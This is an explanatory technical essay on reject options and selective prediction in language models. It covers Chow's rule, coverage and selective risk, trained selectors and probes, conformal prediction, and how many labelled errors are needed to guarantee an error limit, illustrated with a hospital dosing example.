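# Reject options for language models and their need for labelled dispreferred responses

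## What is a reject option, and what is a dispreferred response?

A reject option lets a predictor return no prediction for an input. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's language model how much gentamicin to give a patient whose kidneys are failing. Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, so the right dose depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and blood levels. A model that always answers will name a dose, whether or not it is sound. A model with a reject option can instead reply "I don't know" or pass the question to the pharmacist on duty. Using the reject option in either way is called abstention. Abstaining takes a few minutes of the pharmacist's time, but a wrong dose may seriously harm the patient.

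Most methods for building a reject option into a language model train it on bad answers that someone has labelled as bad. Labelling answers about drug doses takes a pharmacist or a doctor, and labelling legal advice takes a lawyer, so the labels are scarce and expensive. Whether a reject option needs these labels depends on what they are used for, and explaining that requires some older theory and a few exact terms.

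### Chow's rule

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) divide a system with a reject option into a predictor, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to give that answer. (Researchers who work on language models usually call a separate rejector a "selector".) They say a prediction may be unsafe because the input is ambiguous or novel. An input is ambiguous if it lacks the information needed to determine the answer, as when a dose question omits the patient's weight, or if the model cannot represent the true relationship between input and answer. An input is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data, such as a question about a drug that came to market after training.

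The theory of reject options began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the reading of worn or noisy characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned a weight to each possible outcome (an error, a rejection, or a correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. A second paper, in 1970, examined the trade-off between errors and rejections, and the resulting decision rule is now called Chow's rule.

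The rule is easiest to follow as an exam with negative marking. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses c points. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns 1 point with probability q and loses c points with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering therefore pays only when (1 + c)q is larger than c, which is to say when

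q > c/(1 + c).

If an error loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% if an error loses 3 points, and to 90% if it loses 9 points.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule in this form. As a corollary, accuracy among the answers the model gives is at least c/(1 + c), because each of them has cleared the threshold. The paper calls this idealized behaviour. The bound assumes that q is the true probability of being right and that the model follows the rule exactly, and a trained model may violate both assumptions.

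Statisticians usually write the rule with costs instead of points. A correct prediction costs 0, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs d, which is between 0 and 1. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the best classifier rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 − d. This is the exam rule on another scale, with d = 1/(1 + c) and therefore 1 − d = c/(1 + c). For example, an error that loses 9 points corresponds to a rejection cost of 0.1.

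Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding the rule to the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, since mistakes lose t/(1 − t) points. This reverses Chow's rule by calculating the penalty from the threshold, so t = 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams have long used similar penalties, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Most tests of language models have no penalty for mistakes. With c = 0 the threshold is also 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than leaving the answer blank. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit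 for "I don't know".

A model can have a threshold for abstaining even when nobody has set one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports 1,000 trials in which Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google, could abstain but had no instructions about when. In the fitted curve, abstaining and answering were equally likely at a confidence of 38.6%. Under Chow's rule, that corresponds to a penalty of about 0.6 points for an error, which is less than a correct answer earns. This threshold may be acceptable for a quiz, but it is too low for questions about gentamicin.

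### Coverage, selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for errors, which a hospital may not have. The hospital may instead know how many questions its pharmacists can take in a night. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with also solving this version of the problem, in which a limit on the abstention rate replaces the penalty. Or the hospital may know what error rate it can tolerate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces that version to work by Pietraszek in 2005, where the aim is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among the answered ones below a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to add this kind of reject option to an already trained classifier, given some measure of its uncertainty, although guaranteeing that the error rate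 stays below the target requires its own labelled answers. Researchers now mostly use the term selective prediction, which means answering only the inputs on which the model is likely enough to be right.

Coverage and selective risk measure how well a reject option works. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs.

In an invented example, a hospital's model drafts answers to 100 questions and gets 80 right. Each draft carries a confidence score, a number meant to rank likely correct answers above likely wrong ones. The hospital shows only the 60 drafts with the highest scores, and 3 of those are wrong. Coverage is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Selective risk is 3 out of 60, or 5%. Of the 40 withheld drafts, 17 were wrong and 23 were right. Those 23 are cases of over-abstention, in which the system abstained on a question the model could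 have answered acceptably.

| Drafts shown | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score if an error loses 1 point | Score if an error loses 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20% | 60 | −100 |
| 60 most confident | 57 | 3 | 60% | 5% | 54 | 30 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Whether the reject option was worth having depends on the penalty for an error. If an error loses 1 point, the hospital does slightly better by showing everything. If it loses 9 points, showing everything is worse than switching the model off.

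The hospital could have set its cutoff at 40 drafts, or at 75. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under that curve, the AURC, summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the AURC by sorting the answers from most to least confident, taking the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on up to the full set, and averaging these rates.

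Suppose a model gives five answers that, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The running error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.20. If both wrong answers move to the bottom, the rates become 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and the average falls to 0.13. No ordering can give a lower average, and it stays above zero because the last term is always the error rate of the whole set. The AURC therefore depends on both how often the model is right and how well its confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. A model can improve its AURC by getting more answers right, without becoming any better at abstaining.

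### Ranking answers and stating accurate probabilities

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that the model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction, and the invented model illustrates why a calibrated model may still be bad at deciding when to abstain.

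Suppose the model attaches a confidence of 80% to all 100 drafts. Since 80 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But no threshold can separate the right drafts from the wrong ones, because the hospital shows every draft if the threshold is 80% or lower and none if it is higher. Now suppose the model attaches 52% to every right draft and 51% to every wrong one. These confidences are badly calibrated, but they rank every right draft above every wrong one, so a threshold of 51.5% gives 80% coverage with no errors.

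An experiment in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand et al., 2026) shows a related gap in a real model. Models were trained to choose, before answering, between solving a question themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, was trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations, and it learned how often to delegate but not which questions to delegate. It chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics questions itself, close to the 81.8% it could in fact solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had never delegated.

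The difference matters for labels because Chow's rule sets its threshold from the penalty, and so depends on the probabilities being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, as estimates from data generally do. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise advise against using it with estimated scores, and note that a threshold often needs only a good ranking. But a ranking alone is not enough to determine where the threshold should go, such as at 51.5% when the scores are 52% and 51%. Somebody has to mark a sample of answers as right or wrong and find the score where the errors start.

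### Three grounds for abstaining

A model may also abstain for reasons other than the risk of being wrong. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, groups reasons to abstain into three categories.

- **The question.** It may be ambiguous or incomplete ("What causes the symptoms?"), or nobody may be able to know the answer, as with the fastest form of transport in 2050.
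- **The model's knowledge.** The question has an answer, but this model is likely to get it wrong. Their example asks for the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, about whom a model may have seen little text.
- **Human values.** An answer could endanger somebody's safety or privacy, or the question treats the model as a person, for instance by asking it to promise to keep a secret.

The gentamicin question can fall under any of them. If the nurse leaves out the patient's kidney function, the question is incomplete. If the nurse gives all the details but the model is unreliable on dosing, the problem is the model's knowledge. If somebody asks how much gentamicin would ruin a person's kidneys without anyone noticing, the model should decline even if its answer would be accurate.

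Wen and colleagues give each ground a score between 0 and 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all three are 1. Otherwise, the designer decides how to combine the scores, and the system may abstain partially, for example by hedging its answer. The answerability score depends only on the question, while the confidence score also depends on the drafted answer. Human values are scored both ways, since a harmless question can still draw a harmful reply. An annotator can therefore mark a question as unanswerable without seeing a bad answer to it, but has to look at a model's output to mark what that model doesn't know. The argument over labelled bad answers is mostly about confidence, and to some extent about human values.

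### Preference pairs, labelled errors and their three jobs

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. Suppose a nurse asks for a gentamicin dose without giving the patient's kidney function. One response gives the standard daily dose. The other asks for the kidney function and refers the nurse to the pharmacist. A pharmacist labels the second response as better, which makes the first the dispreferred response.

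Many papers call the dispreferred response "rejected", meaning that it lost a comparison. This is different from the reject option, which lets a model decline to answer. But a dispreferred response can itself be an abstention. If the nurse asks whether gentamicin tablets would treat a bloodstream infection, a good answer is that they would not, because the gut hardly absorbs the drug. "I don't know" is a worse response, and training on a pair that labels it dispreferred discourages over-abstention. Wen and colleagues describe studies that train models on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, so that models answer what they know and decline the rest.

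A labelled error is a response that somebody has marked as wrong or unacceptable and that is not part of a pair. For example, a pharmacist might mark as wrong the statement that kidney function makes no difference to the gentamicin dose. Kalai and colleagues use simpler examples in their theoretical analysis, where "There are 3 L's in SPELL" carries a minus sign and "There is 1 N in PIANO" a plus. The term "negative label" applies to the marks on both labelled errors and dispreferred responses, but a dispreferred response is only worse than its partner. It may be correct but clumsy, and both responses in a pair may be wrong.

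When a question has a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer, a program can check the model's responses against it and produce negative labels without anyone reading each response. Yang and colleagues built their training labels this way, checking five attempts at each question. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if one attempt was correct, but required three correct attempts for multiple-choice science questions because a guess is more likely to succeed there. Automatic checking can make mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match check can label a correct answer as an error if its wording is not on the accepted list. Kalai and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, where a language model acting as grader scores a bluff as correct.

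Negative labels have three uses. One is to train the abstainer, which may be a separate selector or the language model itself. Examples of bad responses, whether from preference pairs or labelled errors, can teach it which answers to withhold.

Labels are also needed to set the threshold. In the invented example, the hospital knew that showing 60 drafts meant 5% selective risk only because somebody had marked the drafts. The labels usually come from a calibration set, a sample of labelled cases kept out of training. Preference pairs are of little use here because selective risk measures errors, and a response that lost a comparison is not necessarily an error.

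The last step, measuring the result, again requires individual answers to be marked right or wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues call for an independent test set that represents the conditions in which the model will work, including the kinds of input it should reject. If the hospital measures its error rate on the same drafts it used to pick the threshold, the figure will tend to be too low, because it chose the threshold to suit those drafts. The test set also needs to mark which questions nobody should answer, because otherwise an evaluator cannot tell proper abstention from over-abstention.

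A method may not need negative labels for one of these purposes but still need them for another. For example, a model may learn from correct answers alone when to abstain, but a hospital may still need a pharmacist to mark a few hundred of the model's doses to estimate how often the doses the model shows are wrong.

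## How does a separate selector learn which answers to withhold?

A hospital that licenses a language model may be unable to retrain it, but it can put a selector between the model and the nurse. The model drafts an answer, and the selector uses the question and the draft to determine whether the nurse sees the draft. Because the answering model stays fixed, even a perfect selector can only separate right drafts from wrong ones, and can't correct a wrong dose.

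### The model's own probability

The simplest selector needs no training. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The selector multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer, and shows the answer if that probability is above a threshold.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.9 for both answers.

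Even after this correction, the score depends on an answer's wording as well as its content. "Once daily" and "every 24 hours" mean the same thing, but the probability of that meaning is split between them. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues compared two versions of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). In the multiple-choice version, each answer is a single token, and its probability was a good guide to whether it was right. When they removed the answer options and let models write freely, a length-corrected probability generally did not predict correctness, and it didn't become more useful as the models improved.

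Fluent wrong answers can also score high because of how language models learn. Training raises the probability of the reference answer, but Chen and colleagues point out that this is not the same as lowering the probability of wrong ones. They asked OPT-2.7B, an open-weight model, which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting, and it answered "Vitamin C" instead of vitamin K. "Vitamin C" is a common phrase that fits the question grammatically, and nothing in a training set of correct answers labels it as wrong. Some other scores that need no labels, such as semantic entropy, compare several sampled answers, which takes more computation.

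### Marking one model's outputs by hand

In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024) trained a selector on outputs they had labelled themselves. Their task was decontextualization, which means editing a sentence from a passage so that it keeps its meaning when it stands alone, for example by replacing "she" with a person's name.

The answering model was kept fixed because a sentence usually has many acceptable edits. Training the model and the selector together would mean checking whatever edits the model might produce during training, but the training data contain only one reference edit per sentence. A fixed model produces one output per sentence, which a person can mark as acceptable or not.

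The selector gives each output a score r and shows the output if r is above zero. The costs follow the cost version of Chow's rule, with 0 for showing an acceptable output, 1 for showing an unacceptable one and d (c in the paper) for withholding. The best selector therefore shows an output when its probability of being acceptable exceeds 1 − d. Here the selector learns from labels which outputs exceed that threshold, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's own probability. In their 2023 preprint, Mohri and colleagues note that requiring a minimum coverage instead of setting d amounts to choosing some value of d.

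The loss defined by these costs is hard to train on directly. It jumps when r crosses zero and is flat everywhere else, whereas training works by following the slope of the loss. Mohri and colleagues therefore minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which is never smaller than the original:

e^((α/2)(r − a)) + d·e^(−βr).

Here a is 1 for an acceptable output and −1 for an unacceptable one, and α and β are positive constants. The first term grows as r rises, so it penalizes showing the output. It is e^α times larger for an unacceptable output than for an acceptable one, or about 55 times with the α = 4 used in the main experiment. The second term grows as r falls, so it penalizes withholding. Together, the two terms make the loss lowest at a negative r for an unacceptable output and at a positive r for an acceptable one.

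The constants have to fit each other for this to work. The paper proves that if

2βd/α = d·e^(α/2) + (1 − d)·e^(−α/2),

then the score that minimizes the expected surrogate loss falls on the same side of zero as Chow's rule. The threshold is therefore built in at zero. The paper also bounds how far the selector's true loss can exceed the lowest possible loss. The bound shrinks with the square root of the excess surrogate loss, so reducing that excess by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of 10. This is a statement about average losses over all possible inputs, and it doesn't say how many labels a selector needs to get there.

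The researchers labelled 2,000 edits that one fixed model, an mT5 XXL fine-tuned for the task, made to random passages from English Wikipedia. They marked 1,019 edits "yes", 220 "no", and 761 "title", meaning that the edit used information found only in the page's title or headings. In one case the model expanded "Taylor" to "Goldie Taylor", the title of the page, although the passage itself might have been about a relative. Such edits are usually true on Wikipedia, so the researchers counted them as acceptable, which left 11% of the outputs as errors. If they had counted them as unacceptable, the error rate would have been 49%.

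Some edits took several minutes to judge. Each training run used 1,500 of the 2,000 examples, and so only about 165 labelled errors.

| Selector | Error rate among shown outputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (show everything) | 11.0% | 100% |
| Model's own probability | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Classifier with a standard loss | 5.1% | 64.4% |
| Classifier with the surrogate loss | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Best possible | 5.0% | 93.6% |

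(The paper's text pairs the 5.1% error rate with 90.6% coverage, but its table of results gives 5.5% at that coverage.)

At about half the original error rate, the classifier trained with the standard loss showed roughly 24 percentage points more of the outputs than selection by the model's own probability did. The surrogate loss added roughly another 24 points without extra labels, since both classifiers learned from the same ones. It also made coverage more stable, with a standard deviation across four splits of the data of less than 1 point, compared with about 10 points for the standard loss. Even with the surrogate loss, the selector had to withhold more than half of the outputs to reach very low error rates. It showed 44.8% of them at an error rate of 1.7% and 24.7% at 0.4%.

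### Computing the labels from reference answers

Chen and colleagues had a program mark answers in ASPIRE, a four-step method that uses reference answers to teach a model to evaluate its own answers.

1. Adapt the model to the task using questions with reference answers, 50,000 of them by default. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a "soft prompt", a series of numerical vectors placed before the question.
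2. Freeze the soft prompt too, and generate ten likely answers to each training question.
3. Compare each answer with the reference using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Label it correct if the overlap is above 0.9, and wrong otherwise.
4. Train a second soft prompt that makes the model follow each answer with a token for "correct" or "wrong".

The selector then combines the probability of "correct" with the length-corrected probability of the answer. The strict cutoff of 0.9 keeps most wrong answers from passing as correct but, like an exact-match check, also marks some correct answers as errors. If none of the ten answers is wrong, ASPIRE adds a default wrong answer, such as an empty string, so every question has at least one labelled error.

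Chen and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. With OPT-2.7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, ASPIRE reached 80.3%, compared with 74.6% for the best label-free score on the same adapted model. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, ASPIRE reached 84.4%, compared with 82.2%. The learned self-evaluation alone reached only 76.4% on TriviaQA, below the 81.7% for the answer's own probability.

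More training data substantially improved the AUROC on CoQA, from 67.0% with 1,000 questions to 78.3% with 10,000. These are also early results on small models, as the largest model Chen and colleagues fine-tuned had 2.7 billion parameters.

A year later, Kapoor and colleagues used fewer labels. They collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, each graded as correct or incorrect, and trained three kinds of selector on them. The first was a small neural network that took the frozen language model's last-layer features as input. The second also adjusted the language model's internal features through LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The third used LoRA and framed the task as a written question about whether the proposed answer was correct. The small network was good enough for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended ones required LoRA, and the version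 with the written question did best. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the label-free baselines, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

The selectors also worked on programming tasks, which were absent from the training data. Mistral 7B's AUROC was 66.2% when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true, and 85.1% after fine-tuning. LLaMA-2 7B improved from 56.9% to 80.0%, but it solved only 3.2% of the tasks, so that figure is based on very few correct answers. Its calibration also got worse, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 41.0 to 46.4 points. This selector could rank answers fairly well, but its probabilities were too inaccurate for a hospital to use in Chow's rule.

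GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the answers to open-ended questions by comparing each one with the reference answer. In a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human estimates by 8.7 points on average. In anatomy, the subject closest to medicine, the difference was 14.8 points.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether a selector judges the answer or just recognizes questions that models tend to get wrong. They kept the questions and labels but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones, so the labels could be predicted only from the question. The resulting selector did about as well as the small network on frozen features, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. A selector therefore learns partly from the difficulty of the topic and partly from the content of the answer.

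### Reading the model's internal activations

While a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The basic version, as *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) defines it, multiplies each number in one hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is hallucinated. It is trained on answers labelled as hallucinated or not. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), the probe's calculation takes less than half a millisecond, and most of the computation is in running the language model that supplies the hidden states.

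A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model writes it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on activations recorded after a model had read the question but before it had written anything. The probes predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did, in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A hospital could use such a probe to send a question to the pharmacist without generating a draft first. Training the probe still requires the model to answer questions, and someone or something to check whether those answers are correct.

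A probe of this kind may rely on superficial cues, such as the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained one on 444 programming tasks, using unit tests to label each program as passing or failing. Prompt length alone predicted the label better than chance, so the researchers also ran a version that removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the hidden state.

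Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, instead used labels for whether a question can be answered at all. They compared how strongly a model favoured tokens that begin an answer with how strongly it favoured tokens that begin a phrase such as "don't know". They then located the parts of the network that drive this difference, typically about 5% of its components, and trained a small classifier on their activity. They used three datasets and set aside 500 questions from each for training.

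Across ten models, following the model's own preference led to the right decision to answer or abstain 69.2% of the time. Using the classifier raised this to 81.4% and reduced over-abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%.

Answerability labels can take much less work to produce than graded answers. In one of the three datasets, removing a document that the answer depends on is enough to make a question unanswerable. But as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, their method doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong dose when the nurse has given all the details.

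### Labelled errors, but no preference pairs

With the loss that Mohri and colleagues use, this type of selector can learn to withhold outputs only if some training examples are labelled unacceptable. If every example were labelled acceptable, showing an output would always give a loss of 0 and withholding it would give a loss of d, so the best selector would show everything.

Preference pairs are a poor substitute because training on them generally depends on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the better response scores 3 and the worse one scores 1, the difference is 2, and it stays 2 if both scores rise by 10. The pairs therefore don't determine how scores for one question compare with scores for another, or where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lies. A selector usually has one draft per question and has to decide which drafts to show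 across all the questions.

Training data may look like pairs even when the method doesn't use it as pairs. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses probes to measure how much a model knows, takes one correct and one incorrect answer to every question. The incorrect answer comes from the model's own outputs if it has produced one, and otherwise from the remaining answer choices. But the probe treats the two answers as separate examples, one labelled 1 and the other 0, so it learns one boundary for all questions.

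### A new answering model or a new field

Hand-made labels remain true even if a hospital replaces its model every year, because a wrong dose is wrong whichever model wrote it. Mohri and colleagues warn, however, that such labels are specific to the model that produced the outputs and cannot be reused for another. A new model does change the mix of errors the selector has to catch, but this doesn't make the old labels false.

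Later experiments suggest that selectors can often judge answers from a model other than the one they are built on. Kapoor and colleagues found that a selector built on Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than one built on LLaMA-2 7B itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a single selector, based on Qwen3-8B, on the past answers of several models. It outperformed a Qwen3-8B selector trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers, and it also generalized to two models left out of its training, Phi-3-mini and the larger Qwen3-32B. The probes in *Grounding Probes* don't need access to the answering model, because they read the hidden states of a second model that processes the finished response. A hospital could use that design with a commercial model whose internals it cannot see.

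Moving a selector to a new field is riskier, though some results are encouraging. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia also worked on other kinds of factual question. Kapoor and colleagues' best selector did about as well on social science as on other subjects, even though its training data contained almost no social science. But *Generalized Correctness Models* found that selectors transferred better between model families than between datasets. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on different types of task.

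Transfer between datasets can fail badly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and applied them to HaluEval, which tests whether answers are supported by a passage. Their AUROC was between 18% and 47%, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 99%, so the hidden states contained the information needed, but the TruthfulQA probes were reading them in the wrong direction. Training on several datasets together improved transfer to two other question sets by 42 and 33 points for Mistral-7B, but by at most about 5 points for the much older GPT-2 models.

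A hospital that used a selector trained on general knowledge to screen answers about drug doses could get either kind of result. If the AUROC were below 50%, the selector would tend to show the wrong doses and withhold the right ones. The hospital would find out only by having a pharmacist grade some of the answers.

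## How many labelled answers does a limit on the error rate require?

Suppose the hospital wants to promise its nurses that at most 1% of the answers they see are wrong. To back that promise, a pharmacist has to grade a sample of the answers that clear the threshold. The sample size depends on the error limit, how sure the hospital wants to be that the limit holds, and how it chose the threshold.

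### The simplest case: 299 answers without an error

Suppose the hospital fixes its threshold in advance and draws n answers at random from those it would show. The pharmacist grades them and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, each answer would have a 0.99 chance of being right, and the chance that all n were right would be 0.99ⁿ. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The hospital can therefore claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence once

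0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

A limit of 1% requires at least 299 labelled answers with no errors. A limit of 10% requires 29, 5% requires 59 and 0.1% requires 2,995, or roughly 3 divided by the limit. The 95% confidence means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the 299-answer check at most 5% of the time.

The pharmacist labelled all 299 answers in this sample "right", so the hospital can make its promise without any labelled errors. It still needs a pharmacist who would have recognized an error, but the pharmacist doesn't have to grade the withheld drafts, because the promise covers only the answers shown.

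A sample with no errors is unlikely unless the system's true error rate is well below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 right answers in a row is only 22%. The hospital can allow for a few errors by grading more answers.

| Errors allowed in the sample | Answers to grade for a 1% limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

With 1,049 answers and up to five errors allowed, a system with a true error rate of 0.5% passes about 57% of the time. The hospital has to choose its row before grading starts. If it finds one error among 299 answers and then continues to 473, it gives a system whose error rate is above the limit a second chance to pass, and its confidence falls below 95%.

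### Trying many thresholds

The hospital usually doesn't know in advance which threshold to use, and testing several creates the same problem. If ten unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 40% of the time. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds tested. With ten thresholds, each unsafe one may have at most a 0.5% chance of passing, so the test requires 528 shown answers without an error. With 100 thresholds, it requires 757. The hospital can instead choose the threshold on one set of graded answers and check it once on 299 new ones.

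In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used the corrected test on a medical question-answering system built on Qwen3-8B, which samples eight answers to each multiple-choice question. In the first round, all eight answers agreed on 746 (59%) of the questions in MedQA, a set drawn from medical licensing exams, but 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. They scored each unanimous answer by whether its eight explanations supported one another and whether the answer survived when the system retrieved evidence against it. They then used half the questions to test a series of thresholds and the other half to measure the result.

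With an error limit of 15%, the chosen threshold showed 55% of the unanimous answers on average, and 9.0% of those were wrong. No threshold passed at 10%. When the researchers enlarged the calibration set with more unanimous questions of the same kind (n = 875), coverage at the 15% limit rose to 89%. Thresholds also passed at the 10% limit, with 22% of the unanimous answers shown and 6.5% of those wrong. The model and the score were the same as before, and the extra labels only made the test less likely to reject thresholds that were already safe.

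Without the correction, the error rate can exceed the target. Wang and colleagues aimed for 10% errors on MedQA and set one threshold for all questions directly from the calibration data, but 15.7% of the shown answers were wrong.

### Multiple choice: an answer key is enough

In multiple choice, the answer key labels every option as right or wrong, so nobody has to read a model's answers to mark them. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled cases to turn scores into guarantees, needs only the correct options. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied it to LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model, in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*.

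1. Ask the model each calibration question and note the probability it gives to the correct option. The score is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% target and n questions, the cutoff is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions, this is the 90th score.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff. These options form the prediction set.

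If the 90th score is 0.85, the model keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. When the four options have probabilities of 93%, 4%, 2% and 1%, the model keeps one and can answer. When the probabilities are 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, it keeps two and can abstain.

The guarantee follows from counting positions. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the prediction set contains the correct option. (Papers on conformal prediction call this 90% "coverage", which is different from the share of questions that a model answers.)

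The error rate among the answers shown can exceed 10% even when the sets contain the correct option 90% of the time. Suppose that, for 100 questions, 60 sets have one option and 40 have several. If all 40 larger sets contain the correct option and 10 of the 60 single options are wrong, 90 sets contain the correct option. A model that answers only when one option remains is then wrong on 10 of its 60 answers, or 17%. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, single-option sets were right close to 90% of the time in most subjects, though the guarantee didn't require it. A hospital that wants to limit selective risk should instead count the errors among the single-option answers and use the calculation from the start of this section, which takes no extra labelling if there is already an answer key.

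The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. Kumar and colleagues calibrated on as few as 50 questions per subject. With a single set of 50 questions, the true rate typically differs from the target by about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it differs by about 1 point.

### What happens on medical exams

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. It used 30% of each set, about 300 questions, for calibration, with a 90% target. Each question came in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed the most important fact, and one with both changes.

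Larger prediction sets generally went with lower accuracy, so set size can help decide when to abstain. But the sets were often too large for a rule of answering only when one option remains. GPT-4.1 got 76% of AMBOSS questions right without step-by-step reasoning, but its sets held 2.4 options on average. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o got 67% right, but its sets held 5.71 options on average, apparently all of them. A set containing every option always includes the correct answer, but the model would have to abstain on every question.

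Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain increases a model's uncertainty more than removing a key fact does. For phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, the average set on AMBOSS grew from 3.4 options to 4.3 with the abstain option, and to 4.0 with the fact removed. But part of the first increase occurs because the abstain option can itself enter the set. GPT-4.1-nano's average set grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71.

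The models rarely abstained. On AMBOSS, none of the four GPT models ever did, although removing the key fact lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82% to 65% with the abstain option available. The prompts may have discouraged abstaining, since they told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to select it.

An answer key also can't establish whether a question is still answerable when a fact is missing, so annotators had to judge this. They reviewed 49 of the altered questions and decided that a clinician should abstain on 38. The tested Qwen models abstained on 5 of those 38, and on 2 questions that a clinician could have answered. Seven abstentions are too few to estimate how often the models abstain needlessly, but they clearly failed to abstain when they should have, missing 33 of 38 cases.

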